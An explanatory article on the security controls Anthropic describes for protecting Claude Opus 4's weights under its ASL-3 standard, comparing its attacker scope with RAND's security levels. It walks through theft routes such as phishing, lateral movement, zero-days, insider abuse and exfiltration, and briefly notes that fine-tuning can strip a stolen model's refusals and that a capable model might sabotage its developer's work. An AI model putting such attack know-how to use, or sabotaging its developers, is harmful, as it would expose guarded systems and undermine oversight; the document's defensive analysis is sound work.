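# How Anthropic protected the weights of Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard

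## Model weights and the standard Anthropic activated in May 2025

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a large language model, on 22 May 2025. It was the company's first model released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of safeguards for models that might help someone cause a catastrophe. The standard's two parts address misuse of a model through the services that offer it and theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work.

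### What the weights are

A language model performs a long series of calculations to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. They begin as random values, and training changes them a little at a time until the predictions are good. The trained model's abilities depend on the weights' final values.

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose guidance on weight security Anthropic lists as a reference in its policy, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which is about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and needs only two more things to use the model: computing power, which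 anyone can rent, and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. The architecture is a small amount of information that many employees know, and RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights anyway.

Anthropic has not published the size of Claude Opus 4, but RAND assumes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes of storage. A trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, fill two terabytes. No single AI chip in 2025 had that much memory, so a company splits a model of this size across several chips and runs many such groups in parallel to serve its customers. Because customers expect answers at any hour, the company cannot store the weights only offline and has to keep them on many machines that take requests, directly or indirectly, from the internet.

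Still, weights are easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is scattered through code, documents, messages and people's heads, and which an employee can sometimes give away in a short conversation. Weights are a definite set of files, and nobody can memorise two terabytes of them. A company can track its copies and monitor the routes by which they could leave.

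### What a stolen copy escapes

Anthropic protects its models against misuse by training them to refuse dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, which are separate AI models that read inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material. Slower monitoring systems review the traffic afterwards, and Anthropic can close the accounts of people who break its rules.

Apart from the model's refusals, these safeguards all run on systems that Anthropic oversees. A thief who runs the model on other hardware faces no classifier, leaves no log for Anthropic to read and has no account to lose. A stolen copy keeps the refusals, because training built them into the weights, but fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can remove them. Anthropic conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that this is likely to be easy, and that its tests of resistance to misuse might be impossible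 to pass once the weights were public.

Anthropic could not monitor how a stolen model was used, which is especially serious for the kind of misuse it fears most. Biosecurity experts told the company that a model would contribute to a weapon mainly by helping over a long period, through repeated exchanges, with difficult work that often fails. Single facts, such as a chemical formula, matter much less. On Anthropic's own service, monitors would have months to notice such a project, but with a stolen copy they would have no chance to do so. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied the release, gives the "persistent and unfettered access" a thief would have as the reason for guarding the weights.

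The owner also cannot take back a leaked copy. By RAND's count, this kind of leak had already happened to leading models once, or twice if counted more loosely. RAND cites the leaks of a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Anthropic judges that a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, is a more likely route than theft to the weapons threat it has in mind. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that threat involves large numbers of people with an unguarded model. The judgement seems right if a thief keeps the copy private. It is less convincing if the thief posts the copy online, as happened with Meta's model. Everyone who downloads the files then has the unguarded model, and Anthropic can't patch those copies as it could patch a jailbreak.

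### The policy and its two kinds of safeguard

ASL-3 comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published, voluntary policy on managing catastrophic risk from its models. The first version dates from September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's core as a set of if-then commitments that require the company to put stricter safeguards in place if a model passes a certain level of ability, called a Capability Threshold. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

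The RSP sets two kinds of safeguards. Deployment standards govern how customers and Anthropic's own staff use a model, and include refusals, classifiers and monitoring. Security standards protect the model itself, above all its weights, from theft and tampering. A threshold can require a higher standard of one kind without the other.

Until May 2025, every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2. Its security goal was a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", meaning those who try whatever is easy and move on when it fails. Its measures resemble those of any careful software company: supplier reviews, visitor logs, security training, encrypted disks, and limits on where copies of the weights may be stored.

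The stricter ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups and corporate spies who deliberately and persistently target Anthropic, but not states that mount an operation specifically against it. Neither aim comes with a success rate, and "likely", "highly" and "most" are imprecise. Since October 2024, the policy has specified the result Anthropic must reach and let it choose how. Anthropic has to argue that its measures make it "highly protected", and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument is sound. One of the few figures in the standard is Anthropic's estimate that it would need roughly 5 to 10% of its employees on security and related work. In May 2025 it reported 5.2%.

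### Why Claude Opus 4 got the higher standard

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic training in science or engineering to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the RSP, Anthropic treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is safely below it.

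CBRN-3 is measured against what the same people could have done with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Anthropic admits that this is hard to measure. In February 2026 it wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the evidence that the risk was high was also weak. It has kept the safeguards on. Version 3.0 of the RSP, from the same month, stopped using safety levels to define what future models will need, but in it Anthropic promised to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". Anthropic now lists version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, as current.

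### The announced measures

Anthropic described four security measures in some detail:

- Egress bandwidth controls limit how fast data may leave the secure systems that hold the weights.
- Two-party control means that no employee gets access to the weights unless a second person approves that particular request.
- Binary allowlisting lets a company device run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance.
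- Change management puts extra review and cryptographic signatures on changes to the most sensitive code.

Anthropic says that only the bandwidth control is unusual and that the other three controls follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations. It called the first version of the bandwidth control preliminary.

These four measures are part of a much larger set. In its report, Anthropic refers to "more than 100 new controls". In its shorter announcement, it wrote only that its approach "involves more than 100 different security controls", which leaves some doubt about how many predate ASL-3. In the report, Anthropic describes a few dozen in a phrase each, including encryption, hardware security keys, vetted laptop suppliers and automated alerts. It has not disclosed the rest. A full list would help an attacker plan, and when Anthropic published its intended ASL-3 controls in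 October 2024, it said that it was holding back sensitive details. As a result, outsiders can examine the design of four measures but have to take most of the others on trust.

### How a theft would proceed

Stealing the weights takes a sequence of steps, which security specialists call a kill chain. Anthropic divides the attack routes it considered into stages: initial compromise, then moving through the network or gaining permissions, then reaching the target and exfiltrating the data (moving it out of the owner's systems).

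The attacker first needs a foothold, which might come from an employee's laptop, a software library that Anthropic uses, a break-in at an office or a badly configured cloud server. Gaining a foothold can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into. If an engineer opens an attachment containing a malicious program, binary allowlisting is meant to stop the attack by preventing the laptop from running programs that Anthropic hasn't approved.

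If the program does run, the attacker has access to one laptop, which probably doesn't hold the weights. The attacker then searches it for passwords and open connections that can be used to reach other machines, a process called lateral movement. Anthropic divides its network into segments to slow this down and sets decoys, known as honeypots, to detect it. The October 2024 plans included fake model weights as decoys. Employees have no reason to open a decoy, so opening one exposes the attacker.

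Most accounts inside a company cannot read its most valuable files, so an intruder who has taken over an ordinary account must gain more permissions. The intruder may get them through a misconfigured service or by slipping a change into the code that controls access. Review and signing rules are meant to catch such a change. Even an account with the right permissions should not be enough to reach the weights, because two-party control requires a second person to approve the request. The attacker would then still have to move terabytes of data out of the network despite a limit on outbound traffic and monitoring for unusual flows.

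An outsider has to get through every layer, which is the reason for having many. In an invented example, an attack has five phases (entry, movement, privileges, reaching the weights, exfiltration), and the attacker has an even chance at each, independently of the others. A single attempt then succeeds about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is about 47%. Detection can lower that chance, because a company that notices the third attempt can make the remaining seventeen harder.

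The sum's weak point is its assumption that the layers are independent, because some attacks defeat several together. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker uses it. If the flaw is in a program that Anthropic has approved, allowlisting does not stop the attack. If it is in the system that checks identities, the attacker may gain both movement and privileges at once. The most capable attackers also build novel attack chains, which are new sequences of intrusion steps designed for one target and often include zero-days. Defenders who have prepared for familiar sequences may not recognise them.

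An insider, usually an employee or a contractor, abuses legitimate access to an organisation's systems or premises, and so starts with part of the attack already done. With the same invented odds, an insider who still has to gain privileges, reach the weights and get them out succeeds one time in eight. An insider whose requests for the weights are routinely approved by colleagues only has to get them out, and succeeds one time in two.

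## Choosing which attackers to defend against

The chance that each step of a theft succeeds depends on who attempts it, so Anthropic had to decide which attackers to stop before it could judge its defences. It did this in version 2.2 of the RSP by sorting groups of attackers into two lists.

### The two lists

The ASL-3 Security Standard covers these groups:

- hacktivists, who break into systems for political reasons
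- criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- Anthropic's own employees, although a footnote leaves out those who can get access to systems that process the weights
- state-sponsored programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques"

It does not cover:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with a novel attack chain or by compromising an insider
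- about ten non-state actors that have a state's resources or backing and can build novel attack chains with zero-days

Anthropic does not name the ten. A state intelligence service is in scope when it sends one attack to thousands of companies, but not when it designs an attack for Anthropic.

In the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to get the weights and that states could not steal them "without significant expense". The promise about non-state attackers already excluded the ten or so with the most resources. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this wording with named groups and dropped the promise about states. It described the revision as a clarification in its change log.

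Outsiders debated the change at the time in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong. One participant called the new standard vaguer than the old one because Anthropic had dropped many specific measures. Another answered that it was much more specific about whom to defend against. The first participant then changed position, reasoning that nobody yet knew which measures would be worth committing to. The named groups are easier to check than the phrase "non-state attackers". But the 2025 policy no longer includes the 2023 policy's modest promise to defend against a state that wants these particular weights.

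### Three descriptions of one scope

Anthropic described the scope twice more in May 2025, in different words each time. Its report on activating ASL-3 repeats most of the policy's list, but excludes "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors" where the policy excludes the ten non-state actors. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its controls were primarily aimed at "sophisticated non-state actors".

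An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a group that breaks into a network and stays there unnoticed, often for years. Most known APTs work for states, but the label describes skill and patience, and security companies have given it to dozens of groups. "APT-level" is broader because it includes any attacker as skilled as an APT.

If a criminal gang with no government backing spent eight months inside Anthropic's network and stole the weights, the standard would have failed under the policy, unless the gang was one of the ten excluded groups. Under the report's wording, Anthropic could instead call the gang APT-level and conclude that the standard never covered it.

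The RSP's wording should take precedence, because Anthropic presents the report's list as a summary of the RSP's and reprints the RSP's full wording in an appendix. But Anthropic also uses the report to explain what it built, so the report's looser wording may be closer to what its engineers had in mind.

The report also leaves unclear which state attackers are in scope. It excludes "nation-state attackers" but includes "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups." These are compatible only if the first phrase means states that have chosen Anthropic as a target.

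Taken alone, the announcement's phrase covers the ten excluded actors, who are presumably the most sophisticated non-state actors. It also omits the untargeted state campaigns that Anthropic does commit to stopping. A reader who relied on it would expect more protection against the best-equipped private groups than Anthropic's policy provides for, and less against states.

### Six attack vectors

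Engineers need more than a list of attackers to decide what to build, so Anthropic also worked out the routes an attacker could take and grouped them into six attack vectors, each belonging to a phase of the theft.

| Attack vector | Example | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | An engineer types a password into a fake login page | Initial compromise |
| Supply chain | An attacker hides malicious code in a software library that Anthropic uses | Initial compromise |
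| Physical attack | An intruder plants a surveillance device in an office | Initial compromise |
| Cloud-hosted infrastructure and services | An attacker finds a wrongly configured server that anyone on the internet can reach | Initial compromise |
| Privilege escalation | An attacker with a junior employee's account gains an administrator's permissions | Moving through the network or gaining permissions |
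| Exfiltration | An attacker sends the weights out through another company's file-sharing service | Reaching the weights and getting them out |

Four of the six are ways to get in, and an attacker needs only one. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. It cites the breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords. That attack began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had published a fix more than two years earlier.

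However an outsider gets in, they will usually still need to escalate their privileges and then exfiltrate the weights. Controls on these later steps therefore help against all four kinds of entry. Two of Anthropic's four main measures, two-party control and the bandwidth limits, apply to these steps.

RAND's own catalogue is much longer, with 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them. The catalogue includes methods that Anthropic's summary does not mention, such as bribing an employee, placing a spy among job applicants, and reading secrets from the signals that electronic equipment gives off. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 to be probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, so a company that has excluded targeted state attacks can reasonably work from a shorter list. Bribery is a doubtful omission, though, because it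 mainly requires money, which criminals have.

### Why Anthropic drew the line there

Anthropic first considers who would gain from having the model. The CBRN-3 threshold concerns people with only basic scientific training. Anthropic fears that a model past this threshold could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and it sees no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much. It is therefore worried about individuals and small groups. A state with a weapons programme already employs specialists, who would gain little from a model that mainly helps beginners.

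The RSP has a separate threshold for states, CBRN-4, which a model reaches if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic's working definition is a model that can raise a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to about the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected such a model to need the ASL-4 standard, which would include protection against theft by states, but in May 2025 it had not yet written the requirements for ASL-4.

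Anthropic's reason for excluding states therefore holds only if Claude Opus 4 is far enough below the higher thresholds. Anthropic has to check this before it relies on ASL-3, and it reported that the model did not need ASL-4.

Anthropic also requires ASL-3 security for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It mainly fears that such a model would itself sabotage Anthropic's work, so this threshold gave it little reason to plan for more capable thieves. Cost was probably a factor too. Anthropic wrote that it had weighed the risks of developing such models against the benefits, and believed the safeguards it chose were achievable with enough investment.

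This reasoning has a gap because it is about who would use the model, while the standard is about who would steal it, and these can be different people. A state team, which the standard was not meant to stop, could steal the weights and then lose them, and the beginners Anthropic fears could get the model that way. RAND counts several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. How much this gap matters depends on how likely such a leak is and how much it would have cost to keep states out.

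### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, contains a scale that shows how hard the task is, which Anthropic's lists do not. RAND sorts attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the resources behind a single operation. For each class it defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system is likely to stop most such operations. RAND reprinted the classes in 2026 and renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish the security of weights from the security of research know-how.

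| Class | Resources behind one operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Lone professionals, or good groups making a low-priority attempt | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
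| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and a state's resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, and infrastructure that a state has built over decades | The most capable states, on their few top priorities | SL5 |

To set each level's requirements, RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of the 38 attack vectors would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it addresses, and adjusted the results in further rounds of consultation. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

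A company can reach SL1 mostly by using modern commercial products properly, with multifactor authentication, access controls and regular updates. At SL2, a company keeps the weights only on servers, logs every sensitive interaction with them, and has outsiders review its security. SL2 doesn't cover attacks by insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

From SL3 upwards, a company has to assume that the attacker has some unexpected advantage, such as being an employee, having a zero-day, or having studied the system for longer than the people who built it. The company stores the weights centrally and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. It requires several people to authorise sensitive actions, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and pays an elite outside team to attack it. It must also put two independent layers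 of security between an attacker and the weights.

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software alone at the critical points. It calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave, isolated storage for the weights, and confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. It also bans personal devices near the machines and increases the number of layers from two to four.

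SL5 requires eight layers of security. It also requires protection equivalent to what the American government demands for its most secret intelligence. All copies of the weights, except those in production use, must be kept on a network with no outside connection. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

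### Where ASL-3 falls on the scale

ASL-3 comes closest to SL3. RAND's examples of OC3 attackers are nearly the same groups as those on Anthropic's first list, because Anthropic's work and RAND's were connected. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had based its summary of ASL-2 and ASL-3 security measures on RAND's report, then unpublished, and had consulted the report's authors. RAND described its levels as in line with the voluntary policies AI companies had already published, and cited Anthropic's among them. Neither organisation appears to have published a table matching the two scales, so the comparison with SL3 is an inference.

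Anthropic's and RAND's categories of attackers match least well for insiders. RAND's example of an insider in OC3 is a senior member of the research team, who might well have access to the weights. Anthropic covers only employees without that access. ASL-3 therefore requires more protection against insiders than SL2, which doesn't cover them, but much less than SL3.

RAND and Anthropic also seem to differ on zero-days, since RAND tells a company at SL3 to expect them and Anthropic excludes some attackers who use them. Under the policy's wording the difference is small, because a group with a state's resources probably has more than OC3's ten people and million dollars, so RAND would place it higher too. The difference is larger if Anthropic goes by the report's term "APT-level" instead, because a strong OC3 gang might count as APT-level and be excluded.

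Including untargeted state campaigns probably doesn't lift ASL-3 above SL3, even though RAND's state attackers start at OC4, because RAND counts the resources used in one operation. If a state spreads the 100 people, the year and the $10 million of an OC4 operation evenly over 5,000 companies, each company gets about five working days of one person's time and $2,000, which is somewhere between OC1 and OC2. This calculation understates the threat, because a state can build a tool once and use it against every company. Even so, a company that can stop an OC3 gang should be able to stop most of these campaigns.

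RAND also lists sample measures for each level, whereas Anthropic's standard commits it to a result. In 2023, Anthropic committed to many of the measures RAND lists under SL3, such as sweeping the premises for intruders and giving staff only indirect access to the weights. It dropped these commitments in October 2024, and it has disclosed too little for outsiders to check its security against all of SL3. Some of its measures may go beyond SL3. RAND places strict application allowlisting and limits on the rate of outgoing data at SL4, though it calls for hardware to enforce those limits. The published evidence suggests that Anthropic was aiming for roughly SL3 against outsiders and something lower against its own staff.

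Both scales are based on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce. RAND measures skill in numbers of experienced people, and Anthropic's figure of about ten exceptional non-state actors dates from 2023. AI is making this assumption less reliable. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes hacking operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals, all using Claude. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. One of its examples is a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

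Under the RSP's wording, a group like this stays in scope however skilled it becomes, unless it also gains a state's resources or backing. ASL-3 therefore gets harder to meet as such groups improve, even if Anthropic doesn't change the standard's text. Under the "APT-level" wording, the same group would drop out of scope as it improved.

### One email from three senders

An engineer at Anthropic might receive an email that seems to come from a conference organiser, with a schedule attached. A criminal gang or either kind of state operation could have sent it.

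The ASL-3 standard is meant to stop criminal gangs that want to steal the weights to sell or hold for ransom, so it has failed if one of them succeeds. Such a gang might email an engineer an attachment that tries to install a program bought from other criminals. Binary allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run, should block it. If the email asks for a password instead, the password should be useless without the engineer's hardware security key. The gang may keep trying for months, but it has to earn back what it spends.

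In an untargeted campaign, a state sends the same email to engineers at thousands of companies and waits to see who opens it. At Anthropic, the attachment meets the same obstacles. The operators have little time for any one company, so they will probably move on if their program is blocked. This attack is also in scope. But if the program runs and the operators notice whose laptop they have reached, they can hand their access to colleagues who specialise in difficult targets. The attack is then out of scope, because the state is targeting Anthropic specifically.

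ASL-3 does not promise to stop a state team that wants these weights from the start. Such a team may still open with the same email, because email takes little effort and often works. RAND notes that Operation Aurora, which compromised trade secrets of Google and other leading American companies, relied on targeted phishing. The state team has studied the engineer and learned which programs Anthropic approves. Its attachment exploits a zero-day in one of them, so the allowlist lets the program run. If the email fails, the team can try a supplier, then a cloud provider, then an employee with debts, and it can keep 100 people working on the problem for a year.

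The engineer cannot tell these emails apart, and at first Anthropic's security staff may not be able to either. The staff run the same controls against all of them. The standard's scope would matter after a theft, when someone had to decide whether the standard had failed. That would depend on who the thieves were and whether they had targeted Anthropic in particular. Investigators often need months to establish this, and sometimes they never do. Under the RSP, Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy.

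## Controlling access to the weights, employee devices and code

Any attacker who succeeds with that email to the engineer gets one person's password or laptop. Anthropic's access controls are meant to stop the attacker from reaching the weights with that alone. The most important of these controls is two-party control.

### How a request for the weights works

An employee who needs the weights starts by authenticating with a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer. The key contains a secret that never leaves it, and uses the secret to answer a challenge from the site the employee is logging in to. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its keys as bound to specific web domains, so an answer given to a fake login page won't work on the real one. A thief can copy a password remotely, but to get past the key they have to obtain the device or take over a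 computer while the employee is using it.

The employee must also give a written reason. This gives the approver something to check and leaves a record for investigators, though it does not stop someone who is willing to lie. In a book on designing secure systems, Google recommends tying access to something structured, such as an open support ticket, so that software can confirm that the ticket exists and justifies the access. Anthropic has not said whether its employees cite a ticket or just type a sentence.

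A second person then has to approve or refuse each request when it is made. In many companies, a manager instead adds someone to a privileged group once, and the membership lasts for years. When each request needs approval, an outside attacker has to deceive or compromise another person, and a dishonest employee has to risk a colleague's questions. Google adds that approval means more when the request is narrow. A colleague knows what will happen when approving the copying of one file to one named server, but is mostly trusting the person who asked when approving an hour of administrator access.

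Finally, the permission expires automatically. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 employees each need the weights for two hours a week. If all 50 have permanent access, an attacker has 50 useful accounts to target at any moment. If access expires after two hours, on average fewer than one account can reach the weights at any moment. Security staff also have far fewer sessions to monitor, which Anthropic lists as a benefit of the system. Anthropic claims only that the whole procedure makes the compromise of any one account "less likely to result in exposure to model weights".

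Two-party control applies to people, but the machines that run Claude for customers also have to load the weights when they start. A colleague can't realistically approve every restart, so some software must have standing permission to read the weights. The British bank Monzo (2023) describes a similar division between automated and human access. An automated pipeline makes routine changes to the bank's infrastructure after engineers have reviewed the code. For urgent changes that have no automated process, two engineers can together raise their privileges for a short time. The security of automated access depends on the code that uses it, so Anthropic has to protect its code as well as its accounts.

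### From a recommendation to a working system

Anthropic argued for two-party control in *Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 post. It compared this to a vault that opens only with two people's keys, and pointed to similar rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. It wanted the rule applied to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. Nobody would have persistent access to the critical systems, and anyone who needed access would request it from a coworker for a limited time. Anthropic thought even young AI companies had the resources to do this. It was still putting the rule into practice itself.

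Anthropic set out a more concrete plan in October 2024, when it published its planned ASL-3 safeguards. It intended to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights by combining approval by a second employee with compulsory review of production code. The planned steps were close to the final ones: a hardware key, a justification and an employee's approval, followed by temporary access with as few permissions as possible.

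The same plan promised tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights. For example, a tool can put a thousand questions to a model and return the answers without exposing the weight files. Such tools also help two-party control to work, because they reduce the number of requests that colleagues must approve.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that the system was in place and automated. The system it described was narrower than the 2023 recommendation, because it covered employees' access to the weights but not every system involved in building and running the model. The report also did not mention the research tools.

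The RSP of the same month excludes some insiders from the standard, including people with "persistent access" to systems that process the weights. This may be consistent with two-party control, since someone can administer a server that runs a model without having permission to read the weight files. But it means that a ban on standing access to the weights does not rule out standing access to the systems that process them.

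### Controlling what runs on a laptop

Binary allowlisting works at an earlier stage, when an attacker is first trying to get malware running on an employee's laptop. A binary is a program in the form that a computer executes. Before running one, the laptop checks it against a list of approved software, typically by the publisher's digital signature or a fingerprint calculated from the file. Traditional antivirus software blocks programs already identified as harmful and lets the rest run, so it may miss new malware that nobody has catalogued yet. An allowlist blocks new malware because it isn't on the approved list, whether it arrives by email or on a USB stick.

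Anthropic uses allowlisting to control which programs can start, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) software to monitor each device for signs of an attack. EDR typically records which other programs a running program starts, which files it opens and which machines it contacts. If an approved document reader opens a command line and starts searching for passwords, EDR can stop it and alert the security team.

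Anthropic claims only that the combination blocks "less sophisticated malware". It does not explain the qualification, but both methods have known limits. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program can run code inside that program without starting a new one. Engineers also need tools such as Python, which run instructions from text files, so approving the tool does little to control what a particular file makes it do. An attacker who compromises a supplier may be able to send out a malicious update with the supplier's genuine signature. EDR might catch any of these attacks, but only if it classifies the behaviour as suspicious, and a well-funded attacker can test an attack against commercial EDR products beforehand.

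Allowlists are hard to apply at software companies because engineers constantly create new programs, and nobody can approve each one in advance. The company has to write a broader rule for these programs or exempt some machines, and either choice gives an attacker more opportunities. Anthropic has not said how it handles this problem. In May 2025 it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, but did not say which controls had exceptions or bypasses, or how many there were.

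Other measures protect the device itself. Under the 2024 plan, a laptop that missed critical updates would lose access until someone patched it. Anthropic also planned to buy laptops directly from vetted manufacturers and to supply employees with securely sourced accessories, which would make it harder to slip them a malicious cable like the $180 one RAND describes.

### Segmentation, least privilege and decoys

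Anthropic also has to assume that attackers will compromise some laptops. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, describes how one stolen password or infected workstation can expose everything inside a company's network if the company relies mainly on defending the network's outer edge. In one example, someone who breaks into an administrative assistant's computer could hold a whole production environment to ransom.

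Segmentation divides the network so that a laptop on the office network cannot connect freely to the machines that hold the weights. Least privilege limits each account to the permissions its owner's job requires. A recruiter, for instance, has no reason to open the code that controls access to the weights.

Decoys help with detection and produce fewer false alarms than ordinary monitoring. Most unusual events in a company are innocent, but employees have no reason to touch a decoy. If the fake weights in Anthropic's 2024 plan were convincing, a thief might also spend hours copying a large, worthless file while the security team studied the thief's methods. Decoys work less well against an employee who knows where they are.

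### One stolen laptop

A rule that blocks unknown computers would not stop an attacker who has stolen an Anthropic researcher's laptop and knows the password, because the laptop is an approved device. The attacker could read whatever is stored on it and use any open session. But sessions time out, and the researcher would probably report the theft within hours, after which Anthropic could lock the account.

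The attacker cannot log in again or request the weights without the researcher's physical security key. Hacking tools are difficult to install on the laptop because they are not on the allowlist. If the attacker explores the network from the laptop, they will run into segment boundaries and perhaps a decoy.

If the key was in the laptop bag, the attacker can log in as the researcher and, if the researcher's role allows it, request the weights. They then have to give a reason that a colleague believes. The colleague may know that the researcher is on a train, or may message the researcher's phone to ask. A refusal ends the attempt and may expose it. Even if the colleague approves the request, the attacker still has to get terabytes of data past the limits on outbound traffic before the permission expires.

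The attack is more dangerous if the attacker controls the laptop remotely while the researcher is working on it. Nobody reports a theft, the key is plugged in, and the researcher may touch it to confirm what looks like an ordinary login. The approver is then the main obstacle keeping the attacker from temporary access to the weights.

Google considers an approval system of little value unless approvers can say no, and warns that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing at their desk. It suggests letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals.

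Reviewers may also approve requests out of habit, even when nobody is pressuring them. Anthropic has seen this among its own employees, who review commands before its coding tool, Claude Code, runs them. It reported in February 2026 that this review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought the likely reason was that almost every command is harmless, so people stop being careful. Requests for the weights are probably rarer and get more thought, but this is a reason to keep them rare.

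Refusals also have to reach the security team. If each colleague wrongly approves a false request one time in ten, an attacker who can ask ten colleagues without being detected gets at least one approval about 65% of the time. If the first refusal triggers an investigation, the attacker's chance stays close to 10%.

If an attacker also compromises the approver's laptop, two-party control offers little resistance, because the attacker can approve their own request. The time limit, monitoring and limits on outbound data still apply. The likelihood of losing both laptops depends on how similar they are. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-twenty chance of taking over either laptop. The chance of taking over both is one in 400 if the two chances are independent, but still about one in twenty if the same flaw exposes both.

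Google regards this as the key weakness of multi-party approval in large organisations, where everyone tends to use the same centrally managed workstations. Its solution is to have the requester confirm the request on a second kind of device, such as a phone with tighter security. This protects against an attacker who has taken over many workstations, but not against a dishonest employee, who has both devices, so Google recommends also requiring a colleague's approval. Anthropic manages its laptops centrally and has not said whether its approvals involve a separate device.

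### Protecting the code

An attacker who cannot get an access request approved may try to change the software that reads the weights or controls access to them. Anthropic's change management rules, which help protect against this and other attacks, are stricter for code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure.

Engineers record their changes to code in units called commits. In Git, the usual system for this, the author's name on a commit is by default just text, so anyone can enter a colleague's name. Anthropic requires engineers to sign commits cryptographically, which ties each commit to a key that its author controls. This stops an intruder from passing off malicious code as a trusted engineer's work, unless the intruder also controls that engineer's signing key.

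Extra reviews guard against malicious changes from a genuine account. Anthropic also assigns the most critical parts of the code to named teams. A change that adds a group to a list of permissions may look routine to an engineer from another department, but the team that owns the file would know that the group does not belong there. The security firm Distrust recommends that reviewers sign their reviews, which makes approvals harder to forge. Anthropic announced signed commits but did not mention signed reviews.

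Even good code review can't catch tampering that happens after engineers approve the source code. An intruder in the build system, which turns source code into a finished program, can insert their own code there. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had done this at SolarWinds, an American software company whose customers installed the altered program as a routine update.

Anthropic protects against this with SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public framework for build security. Under SLSA, a build system records which source code it used and how it built the program. This record is called provenance, and at the stricter levels the build system also signs it. Another system can check the record before the program is used and reject anything that does not match the reviewed code. A compromised build system might still sign a false record, so Distrust recommends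 deploying only programs that several build systems have signed. Anthropic has not said which SLSA level it meets.

In 2023, Anthropic proposed extending this chain of custody to AI models, arguing that producing and deploying a model is almost identical to building and deploying software. Provenance for a model would show which company made it but would not prevent anyone from copying it. Build security indirectly helps prevent theft of the weights by keeping malicious code off the systems that can read them.

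Code from outside the company is harder to control. Anthropic scans the software libraries it uses, which can reveal already published flaws. It also verifies packages, which can reveal swapped or altered downloads. Neither check reliably finds new malicious code in a library's genuine release.

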